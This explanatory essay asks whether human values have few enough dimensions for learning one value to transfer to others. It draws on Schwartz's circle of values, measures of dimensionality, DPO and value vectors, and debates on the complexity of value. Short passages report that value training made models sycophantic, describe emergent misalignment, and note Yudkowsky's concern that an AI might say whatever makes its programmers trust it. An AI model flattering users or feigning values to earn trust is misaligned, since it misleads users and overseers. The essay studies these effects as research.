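# Are human values low-dimensional enough for learning about one value to transfer to others?

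## What a value is, and what it would mean for learning to transfer

In psychology, values are broad goals and standards, such as security, achievement and care for others, that guide people's choices across situations. Psychologists measure them mostly by questionnaire and find that they are correlated. For example, someone who prizes power tends also to prize achievement and to care less about equality. These correlations suggest that a few dimensions, or independent axes along which people differ, might underlie the whole list of values.

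This question matters to people who build AI systems because a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, serves users who want different things. Developers also try to give the model certain values of its own, such as honesty. If a few dimensions lay behind all values, a system that learned where a person stands on some values could infer the rest, and training a model on one value would shift others predictably. If values were mostly independent, the system would need separate evidence about each of a person's values, and developers would have to train the model on each value separately.

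### Values, attitudes, preferences and traits

Much of the modern research on values goes back to the social psychologist Milton Rokeach. He defined a value in 1973 as a lasting belief that some way of behaving (a mode of conduct) or some condition worth reaching (an end-state) is better than its opposite (reproduced in *Values*, Encyclopedia of Religion and Society). In the accompanying survey, people ranked 18 end-states, such as a world at peace, and then 18 modes of conduct, such as honesty (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025, *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*).

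Shalom Schwartz, whose theory grew out of that survey, keeps only the goals. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), he defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations and guides someone's life. His theory has ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people one knows), tradition, conformity and security. Nearly everyone wants some of each, but people differ in which they sacrifice when values conflict. Most choices involve several values at once. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

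An attitude is narrower than a value. *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* describes an attitude as an everyday judgement on a specific matter, and values as the more abstract things such judgements reveal. Confusing the two causes trouble in practice. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a short survey that uses the national goals people favour to classify them as materialists, who put economic and physical security first, or postmaterialists. One of those goals is fighting rising prices. Schwartz reports that when researchers replaced it with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially, with the jobs item producing more of them when unemployment is high and the prices item producing more when inflation is high. People's deep priorities had presumably not changed.

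A preference between two responses is narrower still, and much work on fitting language models to people uses such preferences as data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and tells the user to rest. Someone who picks the second reply may care about kindness, or may have found its advice more useful or liked its greater length. One choice cannot show which explanation is right, though many choices over varied prompts might.

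Researchers usually use a language model's "values" to mean its behavioural traits. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) defines values as traits, such as empathy or curiosity, that show in the text a model produces. The researchers avoided Schwartz's questionnaires because the items presume an agent with coherent preferences about the world, and because Schwartz's values are hard to express in a conversation. Instead, they had a language model label the traits in each response. In the samples people checked, at least one of three annotators saw violence in 99% of the responses labelled as violent, but empathy in only 38% of those labelled as empathetic, perhaps because annotators take empathy for granted in a chatbot.

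Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, stay closer to Rokeach, who thought that values show most clearly when they are challenged. They write scenarios in which acting on one value, such as honesty, conflicts with acting on another, such as kindness, and score which value the model's action serves. Either way, a trait is a fact about the model's behaviour and leaves open whether the model wants anything.

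### Measuring values in people

Respondents to Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire rate how much they are like the people it describes, rather than rating principles. One item for power describes a man who thinks it is important to be rich and who "wants to have a lot of money and expensive things". The respondent ticks one of six boxes, which run from a very close likeness to none at all. Researchers convert the answer to a number from 1 to 6. The version that Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey has 21 portraits and takes five or six minutes.

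Some people give everything high ratings. Suppose that 6 stands for the closest likeness, and that Ana and Ben both give the rich man a 5. Ana's average over all the portraits is also 5, while Ben's is 3. Centring, which means subtracting a person's average from each of their ratings, leaves Ana with 0 and Ben with +2, so power is about average among Ana's goals but one of Ben's main ones. Schwartz insists on some correction of this kind because trade-offs between values guide behaviour. Rokeach's ranking forced people to make these trade-offs, since only one value can come first. But a person's centred ratings add up to zero, so when one rises another must fall, and this creates some of the opposition that researchers find between values.

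The usual measure of how closely two values go together across people is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1 or −1, people's scores on the two values fall exactly on a straight line, which rises at 1 and slopes down at −1. At 0, knowing someone's score on one value doesn't improve a straight-line prediction of their score on the other. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one value that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

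Schwartz gave Israeli students both the portraits and an older survey in which people rate abstract words. After a correction for average ratings, power on the portraits correlated .39 with achievement on the older survey and −.43 with universalism, so a student's power score accounts for about 15% of the variation in achievement and 18% in universalism. These shares are small, but noise in the questionnaires lowers all such figures. Even power on one questionnaire correlated only .60 with power on the other.

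### Training a value into a model

Developers shape a language model's behaviour after it has learned to continue text. In fine-tuning on examples, they collect good answers and train the model to predict them piece by piece, until it writes the same way. To train a single value this way, Liu and colleagues generated answers intended to reflect the value and kept only those that did.

Preference pairs carry a different signal. A pair consists of one prompt, two responses and a mark for the better one: the warm reply over the blunt one, for instance. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any response a score. The standard version, which Lambert sets out, ties scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

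$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response an even chance of winning. If A leads by one point, it has a 73% chance of winning, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Developers can then train the language model by trial and reward to produce responses that score highly.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can play that part itself. Apart from a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, its implied score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

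$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the response's probability under the model in training with its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from that copy. Training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further. Some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to behaviour that no pair in the data covers, which would be a side effect of the training.

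A value vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. To find the vector, researchers average these numbers over responses that express a value, average them again over responses that do not, and subtract the second average from the first. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer that fits the value with a neutral answer to the same question, while Liu and colleagues compare it with an answer that opposes the value. Adding the vector to the model's activity as it writes pushes its answers towards the value without retraining, and subtracting the vector pushes them away. If the vectors for two values point in similar directions, pushing the model towards one value also pushes it partly towards the other.

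### Three claims under one word

"Transfer" can refer to prediction, where knowing some of a person's values may help in guessing the others. For example, someone who hears that a new neighbour is devout and strict about manners will probably guess that the neighbour has no interest in skydiving. The guess relies on how values go together across people and doesn't involve any change in the neighbour.

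Transfer can also refer to change within a person. For example, a banker who starts helping at a food bank might come to care more about the welfare of strangers and less about the yearly bonus. Rokeach expected effects like this, and thought of a person's beliefs as a structure in which a change near the centre spreads outwards. But a correlation across people does not establish that such effects occur. In a representative sample of 5,867 Italians, Schwartz found that older people gave more weight to tradition (a correlation of .26 with age) and less to hedonism (−.35). Age alone would therefore produce a slight negative correlation between the two values, about −.09 (the product of those two figures), even if persuading someone to care more about tradition had no effect on how much they valued hedonism.

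For language models, the claim is that training on one value may change a model's behaviour on others. For example, a shop might train its customer-service assistant to be more empathetic and find that it starts agreeing with customers who are wrong about the returns policy. Arora and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained models on 15 values, one at a time. Each value made the models more validating and more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree). Transfer is negative when training on one value weakens another, as with the assistant's honesty in the shop example.

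### The argument for transfer, and how it could fail

The case for expecting transfer rests on four premises:

1. People's values vary along few dimensions.
2. Those dimensions carry most of what decides a person's choices.
3. The dimensions are the same across groups.
4. Language models represent values along these dimensions, and learn along them too.

If all four hold, a few answers would be enough to place a person on a map of values, that position would predict most of the person's choices, the same map would work for everyone, and training a model on one value would shift its other values as the map predicts. We would still need evidence from people whose values have changed to know whether changing one value in a person changes the rest.

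Schwartz places the ten values on a circle, which two axes can summarise. If values had many more dimensions than that, a system that had learned how someone feels about tradition could still make a fair guess about conformity, which is close to it in meaning. But it would learn little about achievement or concern for strangers, and would need separate information about those.

A small number of dimensions would also be of little use if they left most choices unexplained. Values can predict behavior less well than people assume. According to *Values psychological perspectives* (2015), knowing a person's values gives a sense of knowing what that person will do. But among 3,210 South Africans, the value most closely tied to alcohol use was tradition, and Schwartz puts the correlation at −.18, about 3% of the variation. Opinions are easier to predict. Among 395 Germans, conformity correlated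 .54 with a belief in discipline and obedience, or 29% of the variation. A single habit is hard to predict, and values may do better over many choices together. Still, a system could place a person exactly on every broad dimension and pick the wrong reply, because the choice depended on circumstances or on some narrower concern that the broad dimensions average away.

If the dimensions differed between groups, a system that had learned from one population would misread another. Schwartz gives a small example. In nine of eleven samples from seven countries, people who wanted to give the public more say in government decisions tended to value self-direction and universalism. In the Israeli data, those who stressed conformity, security and tradition wanted it most, perhaps because conservative groups were then protesting against the government's policies. A system that took this answer as a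 sign of openness would have inferred the opposite of what those Israelis valued. But the item measures an attitude, and the ten values formed the usual circle in all eleven samples. The example is therefore stronger evidence that inferring values from opinions is risky than that Israelis' values have a different structure.

The premise about models has two parts, and one can be true without the other. A model might represent power and achievement as closely related, much as people do, yet training on one might not affect the other, since many different changes to a model can fit the same examples. Or a model might have a few dimensions of its own that do not match the human ones. Transfer would then be predictable from measurements on models, but not from psychology. In either case, a system could still infer a person's values, because it can learn from survey data that power and achievement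 go together, whatever effect training it to be ambitious has. Human values could also turn out to have dozens of dimensions, and training a model on one value could still change the rest.

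## What "low-dimensional" means and how few dimensions would be enough

People who disagree about whether values are low-dimensional are often measuring different things. They use at least four measures: the share of variance the first few components explain, the rank of a table with people as rows and choices as columns, the number of scales a questionnaire can reliably tell apart, and the length of the description needed to specify a value. The same set of values can have few dimensions by one measure and many by another.

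### Components and maps

Principal component analysis starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each value. To put the columns on a common scale, the researcher subtracts each column's average from its scores and divides the results by the column's standard deviation, a measure of spread. (Centring instead adjusts scores within each person's row.) Each value now has a variance of 1, so ten values have a total variance of 10.

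The first component is the weighted sum of the values that varies most across people, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as values. A component's share is its variance divided by the total variance. Often the shares fall steeply and then level off, and many researchers keep only the components before the bend, or "elbow".

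Multidimensional scaling maps the values themselves. A computer places each value as a point on a flat surface and moves the points until highly correlated values are close together and opposed ones are far apart. A figure called stress measures the remaining mismatch between the distances and the correlations. Much of the evidence for Schwartz's circle comes from maps of this kind.

One common version uses only the order of the correlations, so the most correlated pair should be closest, the next pair slightly further apart, and so on. Shrinking every correlation to a tenth of its size doesn't change the order, so it doesn't change the map. With enough respondents to estimate the order reliably, the map could be a perfect circle even if knowing one value barely helped predict another.

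### Rank, scales and descriptions

The rank of a table is the number of patterns needed to rebuild it exactly. Suppose a table records how strongly each of 1,000 people favours one option over another in 200 choices. If each person's row mixes the same two patterns in different amounts, the rank is 2. Someone who knew the patterns could then work out all of a person's answers from two well-chosen ones. Real answers contain slips and quirks, so real tables nearly always have the highest rank possible, and researchers look for a low-rank table that closely approximates the real one. Reward factorization relies on such an approximation. Each pattern adds one to the rank, whether it affects every choice or only a few.

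To check whether two scales measure different things, questionnaire designers correct the correlation between them for noise, which makes scales look less related than they are. They divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the scales' reliabilities, where a scale's reliability is the share of its variance that isn't noise. Two scales with reliabilities of .7 and an observed correlation of .63 have a corrected correlation of .9, so they are nearly the same scale. If the observed correlation is .3, the corrected one is .43, and the scales are clearly distinct. But distinct scales need not be separate dimensions, just as ten towns can all be in different places on a two-dimensional map.

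Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the size of the shortest computer program that specifies something. It does not measure differences between people. The left–right axis in politics is a single dimension, but explaining it to someone who knew nothing about human societies would take a very long text.

### Ten values on a circle

An invented example shows how poorly these measures can indicate transfer. Suppose ten values lie evenly on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and the correlation between any two is 0.4 times the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbouring values then correlate at .32 and opposite values at −.4. Two axes account for everything the values have in common, which is 40% of each value's variance. The other 60% is specific to that value or is noise.

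The first two components each have a variance of 2.6, and the other eight have 0.6 each. The first two therefore account for 5.2 of the 10 units of variance, or 52%. But 12 of those 52 percentage points are unshared variance, because any two of the ten components include a fifth of it, so we can't take the 52% to mean that two numbers would give us half of what there is to know about a person's values.

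Now suppose that we know a person's scores on nine values and want to predict the tenth. The share of its variance that the best straight-line prediction accounts for is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{\frac{0.2}{2.6} + \frac{0.8}{0.6}} \approx 0.29$$

Here 0.2 is the sum of a value's squared weights on the two large components, and 0.8 is the sum on the eight small ones. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance, so nine answers cut it by 16% compared with guessing the average for everyone. Even knowing exactly where the person stands on both axes would account for only 40% of the variance and cut the error by 23%.

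The result depends heavily on how much the values share. Each row below describes ten values on the same circle, with the same two shared dimensions:

| Shared part of each value's variance | Variance carried by two components | Variance in one value predicted by the other nine | Cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 10% | 5% |
| 40% | 52% | 29% | 16% |
| 60% | 68% | 51% | 30% |
| 80% | 84% | 75% | 50% |

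Some of the unshared variance in real data is measurement noise, which no method could predict. If half of the 60% were noise, the other nine values would predict about 42% of the real variation in the tenth, rather than 29%, which still leaves most of it unexplained.

Predictions can also be better with more dimensions. If 60 values were spread evenly over 20 dimensions, with 80% of each value's variance shared, any 59 of them would predict 71% of the variance in the remaining one. That is far more than in the two-dimensional example, but it would require many more questions. The number of dimensions mostly determines how much a system has to learn about a person, and the shared variance limits what it can then infer. So no number of dimensions is small enough to guarantee strong transfer.

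### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a LessWrong post by Gunnar Zarncke (2026), makes a more optimistic case for low dimensionality. Zarncke thinks the inconsistency of human values may be a good sign for teaching them to an AI, though people often take it as a sign that the AI will struggle. His reason is that we'd expect inconsistency if evolution had squeezed motivation through a few narrow channels, losing detail. On this view, values are learnable only because of that compression.

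To estimate the saving, Zarncke uses a theorem from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An apprentice watches an expert and tries to do as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, a reward that the apprentice never sees. The reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features. For driving, these might include collisions and which lane the car is in. The theorem guarantees success if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

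$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how far the apprentice may fall short of the expert, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. A $\gamma$ of 0.9 means looking about 10 steps ahead, and 0.99 means about 100. Zarncke sets $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 0.05. Looking 10 steps ahead, the formula gives 1.2 million demonstrations for 10 features and 212 million for 1,000. Looking 100 steps ahead, it gives 120 million and 21 billion. Learning 1,000 features therefore takes about 177 times as many demonstrations as learning 10, which Zarncke rounds to 200.

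These numbers don't support the claim that learning complex values would be hopeless. The theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but Zarncke treats it as the necessary number. In Abbeel and Ng's own experiments, a few demonstrations brought the apprentice close to the expert in a grid world with 64 features, and two minutes of simulated driving were enough to imitate a driving style. The value of $\epsilon$ also inflates the figures. It measures a loss in total reward, which can reach 100 over the long horizon, so 0.1 is a tolerance of 0.1% of the maximum, not 10% as Zarncke describes it. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000, whatever the horizon.

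That correction leaves the factor of 200 unchanged, but a later theorem probably removes it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) proves a bound for a similar algorithm without the $k$ in front of the logarithm. Abbeel and Ng's proof requires the total error across all the features to be small, so each feature's error must shrink as features are added. But the absolute values of the reward weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the reward can't exceed the largest error on any single feature, and it is enough to keep that largest error small. Under the newer bound, going from 10 features to 1,000 less than doubles the number of demonstrations needed. Syed and Schapire believe that the same analysis covers the older algorithm.

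I would not conclude from this that dimensions don't matter.

The apprentice needed fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng told it which of the 64 features carried any reward, usually six or seven. Both theorems also assume that the learner already knows the features. A learner that had to discover them might benefit much more from having only a few to find.

Zarncke proposes a test in which a person makes more and more pairwise comparisons on questions about values, while a system tries to predict each next answer. If values have about 10 dimensions, the gains in accuracy should tail off after about 150 comparisons. The test is good, but the level at which accuracy settles matters as much as how soon it settles. In the circle example, the gains would tail off once the system had placed the person on both axes, with 60% of the variance in each value still unexplained. The gains could also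 tail off early because the questions were too similar.

Conversely, a small share of the variance can matter a great deal if it is the part that decides behaviour. Zarncke cites *Alignment is Localized*, a study of what preference training changes inside a language model, in which four components with about 15% of the variance reproduced nearly all of the training's effect.

### One direction for goodness

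One commenter on the post cited emergent misalignment as further evidence. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control the effect. The commenter took this to mean that a very small part of the model's activity underlies its understanding of morality.

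Another commenter objected that such a direction only points to a concept the model already has. A model probably has one direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction shows where a thought falls on a scale of goodness, but the knowledge of what counts as good is stored elsewhere in the model.

The first commenter accepted the distinction but replied that this knowledge still can't be enormous, because a model with 8 billion parameters can store it in 8 gigabytes along with everything else it has learned. That is a very loose upper limit. The commenter also guessed that in a principal component analysis of people's ratings of how good many possible actions are, fewer than ten components would explain most of the variance, with general goodness first and subtler, competing ideas of goodness after it.

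The elephant objection is right about description length, but learning may transfer between values even if they have no short description. A system that has already learned what kindness and honesty are from billions of pages of text only has to find out how much weight each user gives them, which could take few answers even if the concepts are very complicated. Likewise, training could push a model along an existing direction for goodness and change its behaviour on many values at once. The objection would be much stronger for a system that lacked these concepts.

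### Complexity and fragility

*Complexity of value*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), makes the best-known case that values are not simple. It argues that an AI built to do the right thing without learning more from humans would need a large amount of information in its preferences. Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't appear to reduce to one another. An AI that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom if it had little power, because freedom tends to make people happier, but a powerful one could get more happiness from a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness.

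That example matters for transfer because it shows that two values can be correlated in ordinary life, where surveys measure them, but stop being correlated when something pursues one of them hard enough.

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification of a good life might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever.

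None of this conflicts with a low-dimensional account of how people differ. Hardly anyone wants to relive one experience for eternity, and because people barely vary on this, a principal component analysis would give it almost no weight. A system could know exactly where everyone stands on Schwartz's circle and still need to learn the values they all share from another source. Fragility matters most for an AI with great power over the future. An assistant choosing between two replies can miss something its user cares about and still pick an acceptable one.

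Yudkowsky does deny, in one part of the argument, that learning some values transfers to others. He writes that factual reasoning has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Human minds that natural selection shaped to find fruit and avoid snakes went on to discover general relativity. He thinks that value has no such core, only many independent parts, so an AI trained to act well on problems A, B and C may act badly on a very different problem D.

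Language models complicate this prediction because they learn a lot about human values from text before anyone trains them to behave well. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) discussed whether alignment had turned out easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected, given how well OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and keep within moral limits. Good answers alone can't settle this, because, as Yudkowsky had warned, an AI that gives the right moral answers might have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. But the prediction about problem D can be tested by training models on some values and measuring their behaviour on others.

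### Are ten or nineteen dimensions too few?

In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to low-dimensional accounts. They argue that standard surveys use too few dimensions to give a complete picture of the values in language models: 6 in Geert Hofstede's theory of national cultures, 10 in the World Values Survey and 19 in a later version of Schwartz's theory. Their alternative, UniVaR, represents a model's values as a long list of numbers.

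To build UniVaR, the researchers collected 87 values from five bodies of research and had language models write questions about them, 4,296 of which passed checking. They put these questions, with paraphrases, to language models in up to 25 languages and translated the answers into English. They then trained a network to give similar representations to answers from the same model in the same language, and different ones to answers from other sources. They tested whether the representations could identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced an answer. UniVaR was right about 20% of the time, against 0.8% for chance and 4% for the best general-purpose text representation. When the researchers instead trained a simple classifier on top of each representation, the gap narrowed, with UniVaR at 19% and the best general-purpose representation at 12%.

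UniVaR clearly captures something that ordinary text representations miss. It is less certain that it captures values, since it could also identify a model by its style. When Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested it on questions unrelated to values, such as requests for code, accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that style is not the main clue.

The evidence on the number of dimensions is much weaker. The 87 values come from overlapping lists, so many may be near-duplicates. Schwartz's 19 values are scales rather than independent axes, and could all lie on a circle in two dimensions. The main comparison is between UniVaR and representations built for other purposes, so it doesn't show how well a 10- or 19-dimensional version of UniVaR would do. In a two-dimensional map of the representation, answers in Chinese, Japanese and Korean still fell near one another, as did those in German, French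 and Spanish. Retraining UniVaR with 2, 10 and 19 dimensions and repeating the identification test would show how much the extra dimensions add for language models, but finding out how many dimensions people's values need would require data from people.

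## The circle of values and the evidence for it

Rokeach had no theory of how the 36 values in his survey were related, and researchers had little success reducing people's rankings to a few stable factors. Ranking made this harder because, like centring, it makes values on the same list correlate negatively on average (about −.06), whatever people care about.

In *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values* (1987), Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky asked 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany to rate the 36 values instead of ranking them. They also changed the analysis, mapping the values with smallest space analysis, an order-based form of multidimensional scaling. They had predicted beforehand which values would share a region of the map, based on the motive behind each value, whose interests it serves, and whether it is a goal or a way of behaving. The predicted regions appeared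 in both countries.

Schwartz remembers opening the printout on a Saturday night, after the Sabbath ended, and running into the kitchen shouting "Eureka!" (Sanderson, 2017, *I’ve built a good mousetrap and people come to use it*). The journal's reviewers were suspicious of the mapping method, which was then new.

Rokeach's list also had gaps. Schwartz told Sanderson that it left out tradition because Americans of the 1970s assumed that religion was dying. When Smallenbroek and colleagues tried much later to sort the 36 items into Schwartz's values, using a Dutch version, they found no suitable items for tradition or power. Schwartz added items to cover the gaps, and *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992) set out the resulting theory with evidence from 20 countries. The theory describes two basic dimensions that organise people's values.

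### The order of the values

The table below lists the values in order around the circle, so the last is next to the first. The right-hand column shows the finer division that *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) introduced twenty years later.

| Higher-order value | Ten values (1992) | Nineteen values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thought; action |
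| Openness to change | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| On the border | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Dominance over people; control of resources |
| On the border | – | Face (keeping one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Tradition |
| Conservation | Conformity | To rules; to other people's feelings (interpersonal) |
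| On the border | – | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Concern for equality and justice; nature; tolerance |

The theory bases this order on how well one act can serve two values. Defying authority, for example, can satisfy both self-direction and stimulation, but not conformity. Neighbours on the circle share a motive, so one act can often serve both. Tradition and conformity, for instance, both involve giving way to what others expect. Values on opposite sides have conflicting motives, so people who try to pursue both at once must repeatedly choose between them. Schwartz thinks the circle arises from many everyday decisions of this kind.

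Two further contrasts help determine the order of values around the circle. Openness and self-enhancement values concern outcomes for oneself, while conservation and self-transcendence values concern outcomes for other people or institutions. Self-enhancement and conservation values mostly protect people against threats and anxiety, while openness and self-transcendence values are about growth. Schwartz and colleagues count these contrasts, together with the two pairs of opposed higher-order values, as four dimensions. But only two dimensions can be independent on a flat circle, and the two further contrasts are diagonals between the main axes.

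### Testing the circle

Researchers mostly use two methods, which test different parts of the theory. In the first, scaling, a researcher maps the questionnaire items in two dimensions and tries to draw boundaries around those meant to measure each value. The theory predicts that each value will have its own region and that the regions will follow the order in the table. This prediction fails if a value's items scatter across the map, or if a whole value appears among values it is supposed to oppose. Mixing between neighbours counts as a much smaller failure, because neighbouring values are expected to blend into each other.

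Schwartz and colleagues ran this test for the 19 values on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries, about two-thirds of them students. In 12 of the samples, at least 17 of the values had their own region. Nearly all the rest shared a region with a neighbour. In every sample, all 19 values fell within the right higher-order value.

Some of the rules were lenient. The boundaries could bend, and a value with only two items, as nine of the values had, counted as distinct unless the line joining them crossed two items from other values. That test is fairly easy to pass on a map of 48 points. The computer also started from the theoretical circle and adjusted it to fit the data, which could favour the theory, though a different starting arrangement gave very similar maps. I put more weight on the placement of the higher-order values, because lenient boundaries seem less likely to produce that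 in all 15 samples.

The order did not hold up completely. Benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15 samples, putting universalism next to the conservation values and benevolence next to self-direction. Earlier data from the 40-item portrait questionnaire showed at least a partial swap in 58% of 112 samples. Schwartz and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation, but they suggest that protecting nature has become a social norm, which would draw universalism towards conformity, and that the new benevolence items describe care for people one has chosen to be close to. The swap leaves the two main axes intact but counts against the detailed reasoning about which motives neighbouring values share.

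The other method is confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies in advance which items each value should influence, and a program finds the strengths of those links that best reproduce the correlations in the data. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and the RMSEA, which measures the remaining error, adjusted for the model's complexity. Schwartz and colleagues looked for a CFI of at least .90 and an RMSEA of at most .06. Two values also fail to be distinct if their estimated correlation is close to 1.

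Their first model had a CFI of .869 in the samples that used a six-point scale. After they dropped nine of the 57 items and moved one to a different value, the CFI rose to .915, with an RMSEA of .040. In the samples that used an eleven-point scale, where far more answers were missing, the revised model had a CFI of .892 and an RMSEA of .052. The researchers chose the changes using these data, so the improved figures somewhat overstate how well the model fits.

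A good fit here shows that the values can be told apart, but not that they form a circle, because the model lets the 19 values correlate in any pattern. In *A Hierarchical Structure of Basic Human Values*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) built more of the theory into their model. Using the six-point data, they grouped the narrow values into the broader ones, and those into the four higher-order values. The model had a CFI of .884 and an RMSEA of .055, and they had to let achievement belong partly to openness, and conformity partly to self-transcendence. Both exceptions link a value to a nearby group, as we'd expect on a continuous circle. Factor analysis fits best when the clusters are distinct, so the overlap between neighbours that the theory predicts makes the fit worse.

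Another check is how values correlate with things outside the questionnaire. If the circle is right, anything that correlates positively with one value should correlate similarly with its neighbours and negatively with values on the other side. Smallenbroek and colleagues found roughly this pattern for politics in the Netherlands, though the correlations were all small. Placing oneself further to the right correlated −.22 with universalism, −.14 with benevolence and −.16 with self-direction, but .17 with conformity and .06 with achievement.

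### How many values are distinct?

Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour circle, which is continuous. People can usefully distinguish red from orange, but the spectrum doesn't determine how many colours there are. In 1992 he already called the division into ten values "arbitrary" and thought a better one might replace it. So the number of values depends partly on how finely a questionnaire can measure and on whether the finer distinctions are useful.

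Short questionnaires can't separate many values. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, several studies of the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey could separate only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring pairs. This may be due more to the questionnaire than to people, because it has only two portraits for most values. With 48 items, Schwartz and colleagues found no correlation above .80 between any two of the 19 values. *Applying the refined values theory to past data* (2013) also recovered several of the narrower values from older 40-portrait data on 7,352 people in 13 countries.

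The clearest evidence on whether the extra distinctions are worth making comes from cases where parts of a broad value relate differently to the same thing. Universalism as a whole correlated only .09 with age in an earlier Italian sample. In a later one, older people cared more about two parts of it, nature (.26) and equality and justice (.17), but less about a third, tolerance (−.13). Two parts of security also differed in Italy, Spain and Germany. Valuing a stable society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while valuing one's own safety didn't predict it at all.

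The overall gains in prediction are smaller. Schwartz and colleagues used broad and narrow values to predict agreement that it is hard to get ahead without lots of money. The broad values explained 14.3% of the variance and the narrow ones 16.5%. For the view that homosexual couples should have the same rights as married couples, the figures were 13.0% and 15.3%. Part of the gain for the belief about money is unsurprising, since the strongest predictor was a scale about wanting wealth. Both outcomes are beliefs, and narrow values might improve predictions of behavior by more or less.

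The finer divisions make it possible to notice that a person cares about nature but not tolerance, though both belong to "universalism." They also mean that someone who infers a person's universalism from a few questions about the environment could be misled about the rest of it.

### Nineteen values in China

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, tested the 19 values on 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. They describe earlier evidence from China as mixed. In a reanalysis, five of six Chinese samples fitted the circle poorly, but a later study of 10,652 university students supported it. Their own sample has a wider age range, but its average age is still only about 21.

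They gave participants a Chinese translation of the newest portrait questionnaire, with three items per value. The reliability of the narrow values, estimated from how well the items for each agree, ranged from .47 for humility to .81 for nature. The higher-order values did better because they combine many more items:

| Higher-order value | Reliability | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .90 | .931 | .062 |
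| Openness to change | .86 | .958 | .057 |
| Conservation | .89 | .908 | .069 |
| Self-enhancement | .83 | .930 | .090 |

All four models pass the .90 threshold for the CFI, but only the one for openness to change meets the .06 limit for the RMSEA. Wang and colleagues use a looser standard and accept any RMSEA below .10.

A more important limitation is that each higher-order value had its own model. The self-transcendence model shows that caring and dependability, for example, are distinguishable within that value. It can't show whether dependability would fit better elsewhere, because it contains no power or conservation items.

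The map suggests that it would. The four higher-order values formed the expected opposed pairs, but dependability fell between self-enhancement and conservation, on the opposite side from caring. Both kinds of security moved towards self-transcendence, close to universalism. Wang and colleagues attribute the position of dependability to the importance of trustworthiness in Confucian culture, where people who want success must show that others can rely on them. They attribute the position of security to the close connection between personal and collective safety in China.

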